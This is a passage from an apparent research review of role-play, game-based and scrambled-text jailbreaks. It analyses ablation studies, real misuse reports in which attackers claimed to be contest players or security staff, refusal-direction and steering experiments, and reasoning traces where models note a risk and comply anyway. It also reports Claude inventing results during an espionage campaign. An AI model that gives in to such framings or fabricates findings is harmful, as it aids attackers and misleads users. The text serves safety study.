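The game helped in all three cases, by 23 to 29 percentage points, but both papers claim more for it than their figures support. Sun and colleagues call the game the "main source of improvement", although role-play without a game had already added 56 points, more than twice the game's 24. Those 24 points come from 12 requests. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% range of roughly 7 to 41 points, so the game probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

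Hu and colleagues describe the gains from the puzzle alone as "modest" and credit the game with the largest single increase. But the puzzle added the most on self-harm, 41 points against the game's 29, and the adapting attacker added the most on animals, 27 points against the game's 23.

They describe their puzzle step as a scrambled image together with a hidden keyword, but it seems to have been the scrambled image alone. The step's two figures, 40.7% and 14.7%, also appear in another of their tests for a prompt with no hidden keyword, and the final figures of 88.0% and 64.7% likewise match the version without one.

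How much each component adds depends on which others are already in use. On self-harm, the scrambled image added 41 points to a plain request. When the game and the adapting attacker were already in use, replacing an intact image with a scrambled one added only 15 points, from 73.3% to 88.0%. On animals, scrambling added 15 points to a plain request and 25 when the game and the adapting attacker were already in use. No single figure can therefore give the game's share of the success, and the 23 to 29 points might have been quite different if the game had been added first.

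Neither ablation tests a game on its own. The closest is GAMBIT with an intact image, which still has the adapting attacker. This version succeeded on about 70% of requests to GPT-4o, averaged over the five subjects, but on only 11% of requests to o4-mini.

Another of Hu and colleagues' tests gives better evidence that a game has an effect that a character does not. They gave GPT-4o the scrambled images with different prompts, without the adapting attacker. A direct question succeeded on 40.7% of the self-harm requests. Wrapping the question in DAN reduced this to 8.0%, and two other well-known jailbreak prompts also reduced it, while the knowledge competition raised it to 69.3%. The order was similar for animals, and again only the game helped. However, the character prompts were years old, and the model may have learned to recognise and refuse them, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done by November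 2023. A newly written character without a goal would have been a fairer comparison.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Sun and colleagues tried an auction and a contest in guessing how a judge will score an answer. Without the adapting attacker, the auction succeeded on 100% of requests, the guessing contest on 94% and the prisoner's dilemma on 84%. Since all three games worked, their particular rules don't seem to matter much. All three also reward detail, so a simple instruction to be thorough might have had a similar effect.

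A study that isolated the effect of the game would keep the character, the number of attempts and the demand for detail the same, and change only whether the model has something to win. None of the three attack papers does this. Sun and colleagues come closest, and their result is evidence of a moderate effect on one small model from 2024.

### Roles that the user claims

In the experiments so far, the prompt gives the model a role. Reports of real misuse also describe attackers who claim a role for themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to find weaknesses in a computer system the group had already broken into. Gemini answered that a detailed response would not be safe. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking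 on systems set up for the purpose. Gemini responded with information that could help exploit the system.

According to Google, the group kept using this pretext for several weeks, including for phishing and for tools to control web servers. An Iranian group that received similar safety responses claimed instead to be a student working on a final project or writing a paper on cybersecurity.

Capture-the-flag is also a game, but the user claims to be the player and asks Gemini only for advice. The pretext changes the apparent purpose of the request, rather than giving the model a fictional goal that competes with safety. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. If the user's claim were true, helping would often be right, but the model can't check it from the conversation alone.

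The two kinds of role therefore call for different remedies. A developer can train a model to treat a harmful request in a story or game as it would treat the same request outside it. False claims about the user are harder to handle, because a model that ignored all claims users make about themselves would turn away real students and security staff. Google, which could look beyond the wording of the prompts, disabled the accounts and other assets involved and says it then strengthened its classifiers and the model.

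Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much larger operation. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

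Explaining how the attackers got Claude to take part, Anthropic writes, "The key was role-play." The main deception was the role the attackers claimed for themselves, as employees of legitimate security firms who were using Claude for defensive tests. But they also gave Claude a role by setting up copies of it as agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Unlike the traveller at the inn, Claude really did the work that went with its role, but without the owners' permission.

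Besides the role-play, the attackers' software made the requests look innocent by splitting the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and by keeping the wider purpose from Claude. Anthropic considers the role-play the key, but it doesn't report how Claude responded to the same tasks without the false claims, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The deception eventually failed when the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Claude also caused the attackers some trouble by overstating its findings and inventing results, including login details that did not work.

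Both reports come from the companies whose models were misused and describe cases those companies caught. They show that false claims about the user can work in practice, but not how often such claims failed.

### What a claimed role changes in a controlled test

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such claims on more recent models. Their benchmark contains 430 tasks built around software with known weaknesses. In each task, a model has to find and explain a weakness, produce a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write an exploit that uses it for an attack, with a separate request for each stage.

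Explaining a weakness counts as safe, and writing an exploit counts as risky. A proof of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. In the main analysis, ratings of 1 and 2 count as safe, and 3 and 4 as risky. A good model would help with the safe requests and refuse the risky ones.

For 50 of the tasks, the team added a short introduction. In three versions, the user claims to be a student with an assignment, a member of a software company's security team, or a penetration tester with a client's permission. In the fourth, the team told the model that it was taking part in a benchmark. All four are claims about the user or the situation, and none gives the model a character to play or a game to win.

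The subset contains 73 safe and 77 risky requests, which lets us convert the published percentages into counts. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 42 of the risky requests (54.5%) without an introduction. With the student's introduction, it refused only 16 (20.8%) and helped with as many safe requests as before. The least effective introduction reduced refusals only to 39, a difference too small to interpret because Saebo and colleagues ran each condition once.

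Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in all conditions, but the number of safe requests it helped with fell from 39 (53.4%) to 27 (37.0%) when the user claimed to be a student. A real student who explained the purpose of an assignment would therefore have received less help than one who gave no explanation. The other introductions also reduced the number of safe requests it helped with, in the mildest case by two.

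The results for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly changed. There was little room for a claim to make two of them more permissive on risky requests. In the full benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every proof of concept and every exploit, while DeepSeek refused only five of 1,290 requests. Opus 4.8 is more informative because it refused 75.8% of the high-risk proofs of concept in the full benchmark, so a convincing claim could have lowered its refusal rate. Apparently, none of the four claims lowered it by much.

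Strict refusal also hinders defenders whose claims are true. Saebo and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff investigated, leading commercial models refused some of the defensive work, and the company switched to open models that it could run itself.

These figures don't show whether the student's claim made GPT-5.6 Terra itself more likely to comply. Across the seven closed models in the main evaluation, only 28 of 5,614 refusals came from the tested model's own answer. The other 99.5% came from the provider's content filter or from an automatic switch to another model. In a run of the 50-task subset without an introduction, the filter accounted for 43 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44 refusals. The student's claim probably changed what the filter blocked, so training the model to be more sceptical of such claims might have made little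 difference.

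## Which parts of a role-play prompt reverse a refusal

A role-play prompt usually combines a character, a situation and instructions for the answer. The ablations of virtual games added such parts in one fixed order, so they could not show how the effect of each part depends on the others. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested every combination of three parts and measured what changes inside a model between when it reads the request and when it starts to answer.

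### The role-play and the missing system message

Chowdhury and colleagues used four open models: Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3's reasoning mode off. The harmful requests were the 520 in AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. The team wrote a harmless counterpart to each request by hand, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. For example, a request for help breaking into an online account could become a request for help protecting it.

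They placed both versions in four role-play frames, which cast the model as an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a member of a team that simulates attacks, or a historian of security breaches. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. In role-play, they refused 0% to 10.4%, averaged over the four frames.

These two conditions also differed in the system message, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The plain requests came with one telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts had none. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the fall in refusals therefore measures the combined effect of adding the role-play and dropping the system message. Gemma's chat format does not accept system messages, so for Gemma only the role-play changed. Its refusals still fell from 52.7%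 to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

However, Gemma's refusal rates for plain requests are probably too low. For every model except Qwen3, a phrase-matching program identified refusals. When language models judged a new set of Gemma's answers to 257 of the AdvBench requests, they counted 98.8% as refusals. The program probably missed many refusals, since both figures could be right only if these 257 requests included nearly all the ones that Gemma refused. It classed any long answer with at least two phrases typical of instructions as a non-refusal, even if the answer also contained a refusal, so it could misclassify a refusal followed by safe advice.

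### Eight combinations of three parts

The second experiment avoids both problems. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations with the same system-message policy. For Marta's lemon cake, the persona would be the head baker, the scenario would be the apprentice's question aboard the steamship, and the closing instructions might be to write a numbered recipe in Marta's voice.

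This experiment used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. Judge models classified each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or neither. The table gives the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four frames.

| Parts around the request | Refused | Harmful compliance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
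| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

Refusals fell from 78.0% to 4.4% even though the system-message policy stayed the same, so the missing system message cannot be the main reason refusals fell in the first experiment.

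No part of the role-play prompt had much effect alone, but together the parts had a large one. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

In these frames, the scenario and closing instructions drew harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests without any persona, so the results don't support the common attribution of these jailbreaks mainly to the character. The persona still contributed, adding only 3.7 points to a plain request in the three-model averages but 31.2 points to one that already included the scenario. Averaging each part's contribution over the six possible orders of adding the three parts is a fair way to divide the total rise of 66 points. It gives the persona about 15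 points, the scenario 24 and the closing instructions 27.

The high share for the closing instructions fits the suspicion that virtual games succeed partly because they reward detail. It doesn't confirm that suspicion, because the closing instructions combined a task, rules and an answer format, and the team always added or removed all three together. The persona segment also combined the character with its assignment.

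Harmful compliance again differed between prompts with nearly equal refusal rates. It was 15 points higher with the scenario and closing instructions (23.7% refusals) than with the persona and scenario (23.6% refusals).

The judging adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. Resampling the requests gives a 95% interval of 10.8 to 14.0 points for the persona's 12.4-point effect. But the judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, and they had counted 8,001 of those as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects, giving every uncertain answer and every answer classed as "other" the label that changed the result most. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions would still add at least 9.9 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario would add at least 17.9. The persona's effect could be anything from a fall of 26.5 points to a rise of 46.3. Errors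 that extreme are unlikely, but people did not check a representative sample of the labels, so smaller errors can't be ruled out.

### The kind of character matters

All four of these frames use respectable professionals. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared characters with different morals. They used 80 characters from an existing role-play dataset, which sorts them into four levels, from moral paragons such as Superman to villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited it and tested eight models on the resulting 400 cases. One condition used the task alone, another added the character, and a third also rewrote the task as a scene from the character's world. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models.

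| Model | Task alone | Paragon | Villain | Villain in a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 22.0% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 14.1% | 74.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 40.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.7% | 18.9% | 35.9% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

A virtuous character made all five models safer than no character did. A villain made three of them much less safe, but not Llama 3.1-70B or GPT-OSS-20B. With the rewritten scene, attack success rose sharply for most of the models when the character was merely selfish rather than flawed but good. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 27.0% to 83.7%, so a character doesn't have to be a villain to have this effect.

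Each character had its own tasks, so Qin and colleagues tested whether the villains' tasks were easier by swapping them with the paragons' on Qwen3-32B. Villains succeeded on 59% of the tasks in each set, while paragons succeeded on 27% of their own tasks and 18% of the villains'. The character therefore made a difference of 32 to 41 percentage points, which is large but smaller than the gap of 50 to 70 points in this model's main results.

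In this study, the character usually mattered more than the scene, while in the eight-way comparison the persona mattered least. The two results are compatible because the characters and tasks differed. A threat analyst's job gives a model little reason to help with a crime, whereas a villain would help. Qin's tasks already contained persuasive language, and several models complied with about half of them without any character, so a scene may have had less to add. An estimate of how much "the persona" contributes to a jailbreak is therefore specific to the characters and requests tested.

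### The refusal direction

Researchers study how role-play changes a model's response by comparing the model's hidden states. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, and the difference between two points as an arrow with a length and a direction.

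Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated the average hidden state for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r, is called the refusal direction. If r̂ is the same arrow scaled to length 1, the part of a hidden state h that lies along it can be removed with

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues removed this part at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. When they added r to the hidden states instead, the models refused harmless requests.

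Later work found that a single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those due to safety concerns, missing abilities and unclear questions, and finds a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The earlier finding that a simple change to the hidden states can switch refusal on or off still holds.

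It is also unclear what the direction represents. The requests a model refuses are normally the harmful ones, so comparing harmful with harmless requests mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Comparing refused with answered prompts, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does, has the same problem. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Changing the two had different effects. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing while its hidden states still marked the request as harmful.

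When a role-play prompt succeeds, the model might have failed to detect that the request is harmful, or detected it and answered anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by measuring hidden states at the request and at the answer start. The answer start is a few fixed tokens that mark the beginning of the model's turn, and they are the last tokens the model processes before it generates its answer.

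### Measuring the contrast between harmful and harmless

At each place, the team calculated how far the harmful requests lay from their harmless counterparts, first in plain form and then in role-play:

r = (average state for plain harmful requests) − (average state for plain harmless requests)

δ = (average state for harmful requests in role-play) − (average state for harmless requests in role-play)

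Each of these differences is a harmful–benign contrast. The projection score measures how much of the plain contrast remains in role-play:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r).

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means the contrast along the original direction is as strong as before, and a score of 0 means no contrast remains along that direction.

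For simplicity, this invented example uses hidden states of only two numbers and the same plain contrast in both places. The experiment calculates a separate plain contrast for each place.

| Condition | Harmful average | Harmless average | Contrast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | r = (4, 3) | 25/25 = 1 |
| Role-play, at the request | (8, 2) | (3, 2) | δ = (5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
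| Role-play, at the answer start | (3, 5) | (3, 4) | δ = (0, 1) | 3/25 = 0.12 |

The contrast still has a length of 5 at the request, but it points in a somewhat different direction. At the start of the answer, it has also shrunk to a fifth of its original length.

The real results were similar. Chowdhury and colleagues took only requests that a model had refused in plain form, and compared those it no longer refused in role-play with those it still refused. On AdvBench, reversed refusals in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the answer start, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. Where the refusal held, the score at the answer start was 0.26 to 0.30. HarmBench showed the same pattern, with 0.17 to 0.25 at the answer start for reversed refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 for those that held. They could not make this comparison for Qwen3, because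 it refused none of these requests in role-play.

In this pattern, which the team calls "safety-relay attenuation", the distinction between harmful and harmless remains strong at the request but weakens before the answer begins. The pattern also appeared in Gemma, so it did not require the missing system message. The gap between reversed and retained refusals remained when the team used the same reference for both groups and left out frames with few retained refusals.

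The pattern fits the idea that the model detects harm and answers anyway, but there are three reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

These models process text from left to right, so the closing instructions cannot affect the hidden states of a request that comes before them. This explains part of the stability at the request. But the persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have changed its hidden states, so the high score is still somewhat informative.

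A low score at the answer start also has a plausible explanation. The models hardly ever refused the harmless requests, so once role-play has reversed a refusal, the model is about to answer both the harmful and the harmless version. Its states are therefore probably more alike just before it answers.

Finally, a contrast can shrink because either average moves. The role-play could weaken the signs of harm in the harmful prompt or make its harmless counterpart look more harmful. The second possibility matters because the model often answered the harmless counterparts badly in role-play. In one test of Llama, with the attack-simulation frame but no persona, judge models rated 31.4% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful and only 14.3% as useful. More than half of the answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The team did not have the counterparts checked independently, and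 says that these results could reflect real drift into harmful content, ambiguous answers about defence or mistakes by the judge.

### What restoring the internal states shows

Editing hidden states gives stronger evidence, because the prompt stays the same. In an experiment they call repair, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the contrast at the answer start:

h′ = h + α(r − δ).

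In the invented example, r − δ is (4, 2). Adding it with a strength α of 1 moves the harmful average from (3, 5) to (7, 7). Subtracting the harmless average of (3, 4) from this gives (4, 3), the original contrast.

With the best choice of layer and strength, this edit restored refusals in 100% of the reversed cases in Llama under all four frames, but in only 71.1% in Qwen2.5 under the academic frame on AdvBench. In Qwen3, refusals rose by 99.2 points under the attack-simulation frame and by 0.2 points under the military one. These results show that the hidden states at the start of the answer can determine whether a model refuses, though not with every prompt.

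These figures come from a search for influential layers, and the team tested the edits on the same requests it used to calculate them. The best results also came at strengths of 1.5 to 3, so the edits did well more than restore the original contrast between the states.

A later experiment used separate requests and examined one part of the role-play at a time. To undo the effect of the scenario, the team used about a quarter of the AdvBench requests to calculate the difference between the average hidden states at the start of the answer with and without the scenario. They then steered the hidden states of other prompts towards the average without the scenario, but left its text in place. The table gives the changes in percentage points on 258 requests, for prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona. Each figure averages two frames and two layers.

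| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The edit made Gemma refuse almost all requests, including 88.6% of the harmless ones. It evidently strengthened the model's tendency to refuse without restoring its ability to tell which requests it should refuse. Arditi and colleagues similarly caused refusals of harmless requests by adding the refusal direction.

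Llama's average of 33.5 points combines very different results from the two layers. At layer 13, steering cut harmful compliance by 91.1 points in one frame and 70.9 in the other, but raised refusals of harmless requests by about 66 points. At layer 12, the effect was smaller but fairly selective. Steering cut harmful compliance by 31.0 and 24.8 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about one point.

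When the prompt included a persona, steering against the scenario had less effect in three of the four models. It reduced harmful compliance by only 14.1 points in Llama and no longer reduced it in Qwen3. Steering barely changed the persona's own contribution, except in Gemma. The test was not completely independent because most of the 258 requests had also appeared in the team's earlier analyses, although the team had not used them to calculate these edits.

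Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for more specific causes in Llama. An attention head is a small part of a layer that brings information from other tokens to the current one. For each request, the team recorded the outputs of three attention heads without the scenario, then substituted them when the scenario was present. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. The substitution was much more selective than steering, although few of the answers to harmless requests were useful even before it.

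The function of these heads is still unclear. The team suspected that they respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. On 32 requests, Llama refused every prompt that told it to carry out the activity, but gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of prompts that told it to analyse the same activity. Replacing the heads' output on the analysis prompts with their output on the prompts to carry out the activity cut harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. But swapping outputs between differently worded analysis prompts also changed compliance, by −12.5 and +25.0 points, so the heads may respond to the wording instead. The difference in Llama's answers still suggests that some models refuse a request to carry out a crime much more readily than a request for an analysis that contains the same information.

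### Models that write down the risk and comply

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate text, or reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces provide another way to check whether a model fails to recognize the harm. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini examine the traces of four models playing villains in rewritten scenes. GPT-4o-mini looked for recognition that the request was harmful, and for arguments that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. The second pattern comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify harmful acts to themselves. The team uses the theory to classify text and does not claim that models have such mental states.

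Recognition of the risk appeared in 54.1% to 66.0% of traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, and in 92.9% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. The appeal to character appeared in about 90% to 94% of traces from the first three models, but in only 17.2% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever complied. Recognition alone therefore does not distinguish the models that complied from the one that refused.

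The paper's headline claim is that in 92% of successful jailbreaks with villains, the model identified the harm and then justified complying. This figure is too high for the three models that usually complied. With Qwen3-32B, 86 of 100 villain cases succeeded, but the model recognised the risk in only 66 of the 100 traces. At most 66 of the 86 successes (77%) can therefore fit the description, and the model must have recognised the risk in at least 52 (60%), since it failed to do so in only 34 traces. The 92% figure matches the share of all Qwen3-32B's villain traces in which the model appealed to the character, whether or not it recognised the risk.

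Even by the corrected range, Qwen3-32B usually noted the risk before complying. Its appeals to character are harder to interpret, because the instruction to stay in character may itself lead the model to write about doing so. A judge that saw only the trace correctly predicted in 93.5% of cases whether the model would comply, but this doesn't show that the written argument caused the decision.

Other jailbroken models also write about risks before they comply. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces of four open reasoning models. About 8.5% of the sentences noted a risk, referred to a rule or suggested a safer alternative. One label covers sentences that state a need to refuse and then override it, and another covers adopting a persona that bypasses normal limits. The collection contains only traces that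 turned out at least partly harmful, so it can't show how often stating that need leads to a refusal.

The traces and the hidden states both suggest that role-play often works even when the model recognises the harm, though neither is conclusive. If so, making a model better at recognising harmful requests may help less than making that recognition affect its answer.

### Reasoning mode and larger models

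Reasoning hardly helped Qwen3-14B refuse harmful role-play requests. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the role-play test with reasoning switched on, which might help a model refuse if it often detects the harm. Harmful compliance went from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench, and the model refused at most 0.5% of the requests. Some of the small fall on AdvBench may come from unfinished answers, because the reasoning and the answer had to fit within 1,536 tokens, and a missing answer did not count as harmful.

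The projection score at the answer start stayed low in this test, at 0.072 on AdvBench and 0.009 on HarmBench. The team measured it before the model began to reason, so these scores don't show whether the contrast returned by the time the model wrote its final answer.

Reasoning made more difference in Conley and Chang's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, where it roughly halved the success of conversational attacks. The attacks and models differ too much to compare the two results directly, but they suggest that reasoning alone is not a safeguard. Its effect may depend on whether the developer has trained the model to use it for safety decisions.

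The internal results are difficult to extend to larger models. The four main models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and even among them the effect of steering against the scenario ranged from 13 to 72 points. The detailed work on attention heads covers only one model and one frame. All four frames concern security, and all the requests are in English. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar weakening at the start of the answer with program-generated role-play prompts, but they used only 50 requests per model.

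Qin's result for Gemini 3 Flash shows that the character's influence is not confined to small open models. But the two Claude models in Franco's test gave almost no harmful answers to fixed disguises, so there would be few reversed refusals to explain. Outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of these closed models. Where a separate filter produces most of the refusals, as in Saebo and colleagues' tests, the model's hidden states would not explain them.

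## How well models read scrambled text

A shuffled request can draw out a harmful answer only if the model works out what the request means. Studies on harmless text, such as news reports, idioms and mathematics, give some idea of how well models read scrambled input.

### Scrambled letters and shuffled words

Scrambling the letters within each word of "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" gives "iegv em a eprcei rfo nmeol ekac". Shuffling the words instead gives "cake a lemon me for recipe give". People can read both with some effort, but the two are very different for a language model.

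A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each with a number, so the model receives numbers instead of letters. A common word such as "lemon" is often a single token, while "nmeol" is not on the list, so the tokenizer builds it from fragments such as "n", "me" and "ol". The numbers for those fragments don't show that together they have the same letters as "lemon". Shuffling whole words mostly leaves the tokens intact and changes only their order.

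The best model of 2023 could read text with scrambled letters. For these reasons, one might have expected scrambled letters to make text unreadable to a model, and shuffled words only to make it harder to read.

### GPT-4 and scrambled letters

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, asked models to restore 418 scrambled sentences. The sentences came from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The researchers scrambled either all the letters in each word or all but the first and last.

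The team scored the results by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of the damage that the model repaired:

recovery rate = (distance of scrambled text from original − distance of restored text from original) / (distance of scrambled text from original).

A perfect restoration scores 100%. A score below zero means that the model's version was further from the original than the scrambled text was.

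In a second test, the models answered 346 multiple-choice questions about a scrambled passage. GPT-4 was right 97.69% of the time with the original passage and 93.35% with every word scrambled. But it was right 62.14% of the time when random letters replaced the words, so it could often guess the answer without the passage. Cao and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the gain in accuracy from the passage remained after scrambling. For GPT-4, this was (93.35 − 62.14) / (97.69 − 62.14), or 87.8%.

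| Model | Recovery, first and last letters kept | Recovery, all letters scrambled | Benefit of passage kept, all letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Falcon-180B | 82.7% | below 0 | 28.4% |
| Llama 2-70B | 71.3% | below 0 | 34.3% |

The five models did similarly well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but only GPT-4 was hardly affected when those letters moved. The last two rows show that Falcon and Llama 2 could not restore fully scrambled sentences but could still make some use of them to answer questions. This may be partly because restoring text is an unusual task and weaker models follow its instructions badly, which is why Cao and colleagues included the question-answering test.

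Another test scrambled the letters of the question itself, which is closer to a scrambled request, but left the numerals and answer choices intact. On mathematical word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Cao and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4, so they don't know where its ability to read scrambled text came from, but they found that training helps. After they trained Llama 2-13B on Wikipedia articles with some of the words scrambled, it restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180B, which is more than ten times as large. Training on milder, typo-like errors also helped when the first letter stayed in place. Models may therefore learn part of this skill from ordinary typos in pretraining text.

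### Word form and context

A reader could recognise "relatinioshp" from its letters or guess it from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two sources of information in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers used 7,556 passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, each with a target word of at least ten letters that was normally a single token. They kept the word's first and last letters in place and scrambled the rest at five levels, from none to all. Independently, they replaced the surrounding words with underscores, also at five levels from none to all. For each of the 25 combinations, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word and its hidden state at the intact word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in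 the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

In the first layer, the scrambled word's state was unrelated to the original word's state. The similarity between the two then generally rose from layer to layer. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, it came close to 1 by the final layer, but with all of them scrambled it reached only about 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for badly scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Removing context made almost no difference at any level of scrambling, apart from a slight drop when none remained. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the word's form.

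That conclusion holds for the hidden state Wang and colleagues measured, but it may not hold for the model's answers, which they did not test. Words after the scrambled one can't influence its hidden state, but they can influence the answer, because the model writes it after reading the whole sentence. Long scrambled words also need little context to identify, since hardly any other word has the same letters as "relationship".

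Short words are more ambiguous when scrambled. Scrambling the inner letters makes "form" and "from" indistinguishable, and scrambling all the letters does the same to "listen" and "silent". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such cases in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 0.12% of the distinct words could be confused with another when the first and last letters stayed fixed, and 1.27% could when all the letters moved.

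The problem arises more often in a text than these percentages suggest, because the confusable words include very common ones such as "how" and "who". In a corpus of roughly 100 million words, the 13,904 words that become ambiguous when all letters can move appear about 36 million times, an average of 2,567 times each.

Context is usually enough to identify an ambiguous scrambled word. Sperduti and Moreo removed each ambiguous word from its sentence and checked which candidate was ranked most likely by BERT, an older model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. BERT ranked the right candidate first about 97% of the time in both conditions. This task is easier than reading a sentence in which every word is scrambled, because the rest of the sentence was intact.

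### Where a shuffled sentence becomes ambiguous

With shuffled words, the model recognises each word easily but may not know how they fit together. How serious this is depends on how far the words have moved. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) provides a scale for this, based on the distance d, the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that would restore the original order. It draws shuffled versions at random with

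probability of an order ∝ e^(−θd),

where θ sets how strongly the original order is preferred. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely. At θ = 1, each additional swap makes an order about 2.7 times less likely, so most words stay near their original places. The first two rows below are the paper's own example, and the other two continue it.

| Shuffling | Words | Swaps needed to restore |
|---|---|---|
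| None | the robot paints the cat | 0 |
| Light | robot the paints cat the | 2 |
| Heavy | robot cat the the paints | 5 |
| Heavy | the cat paints the robot | 5 |

After light shuffling, the robot still comes before the verb and the cat after it, so the original meaning is obvious. In the third row, the verb no longer separates the two, and the words fit "the robot paints the cat" and "the cat paints the robot" equally well. A reader can only choose the more plausible meaning. A robot is more likely than a cat to paint, so this gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong one if the original had said that the cat paints the robot. The fourth row is worse because shuffling has produced a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, and nothing in it suggests that a word is out of place.

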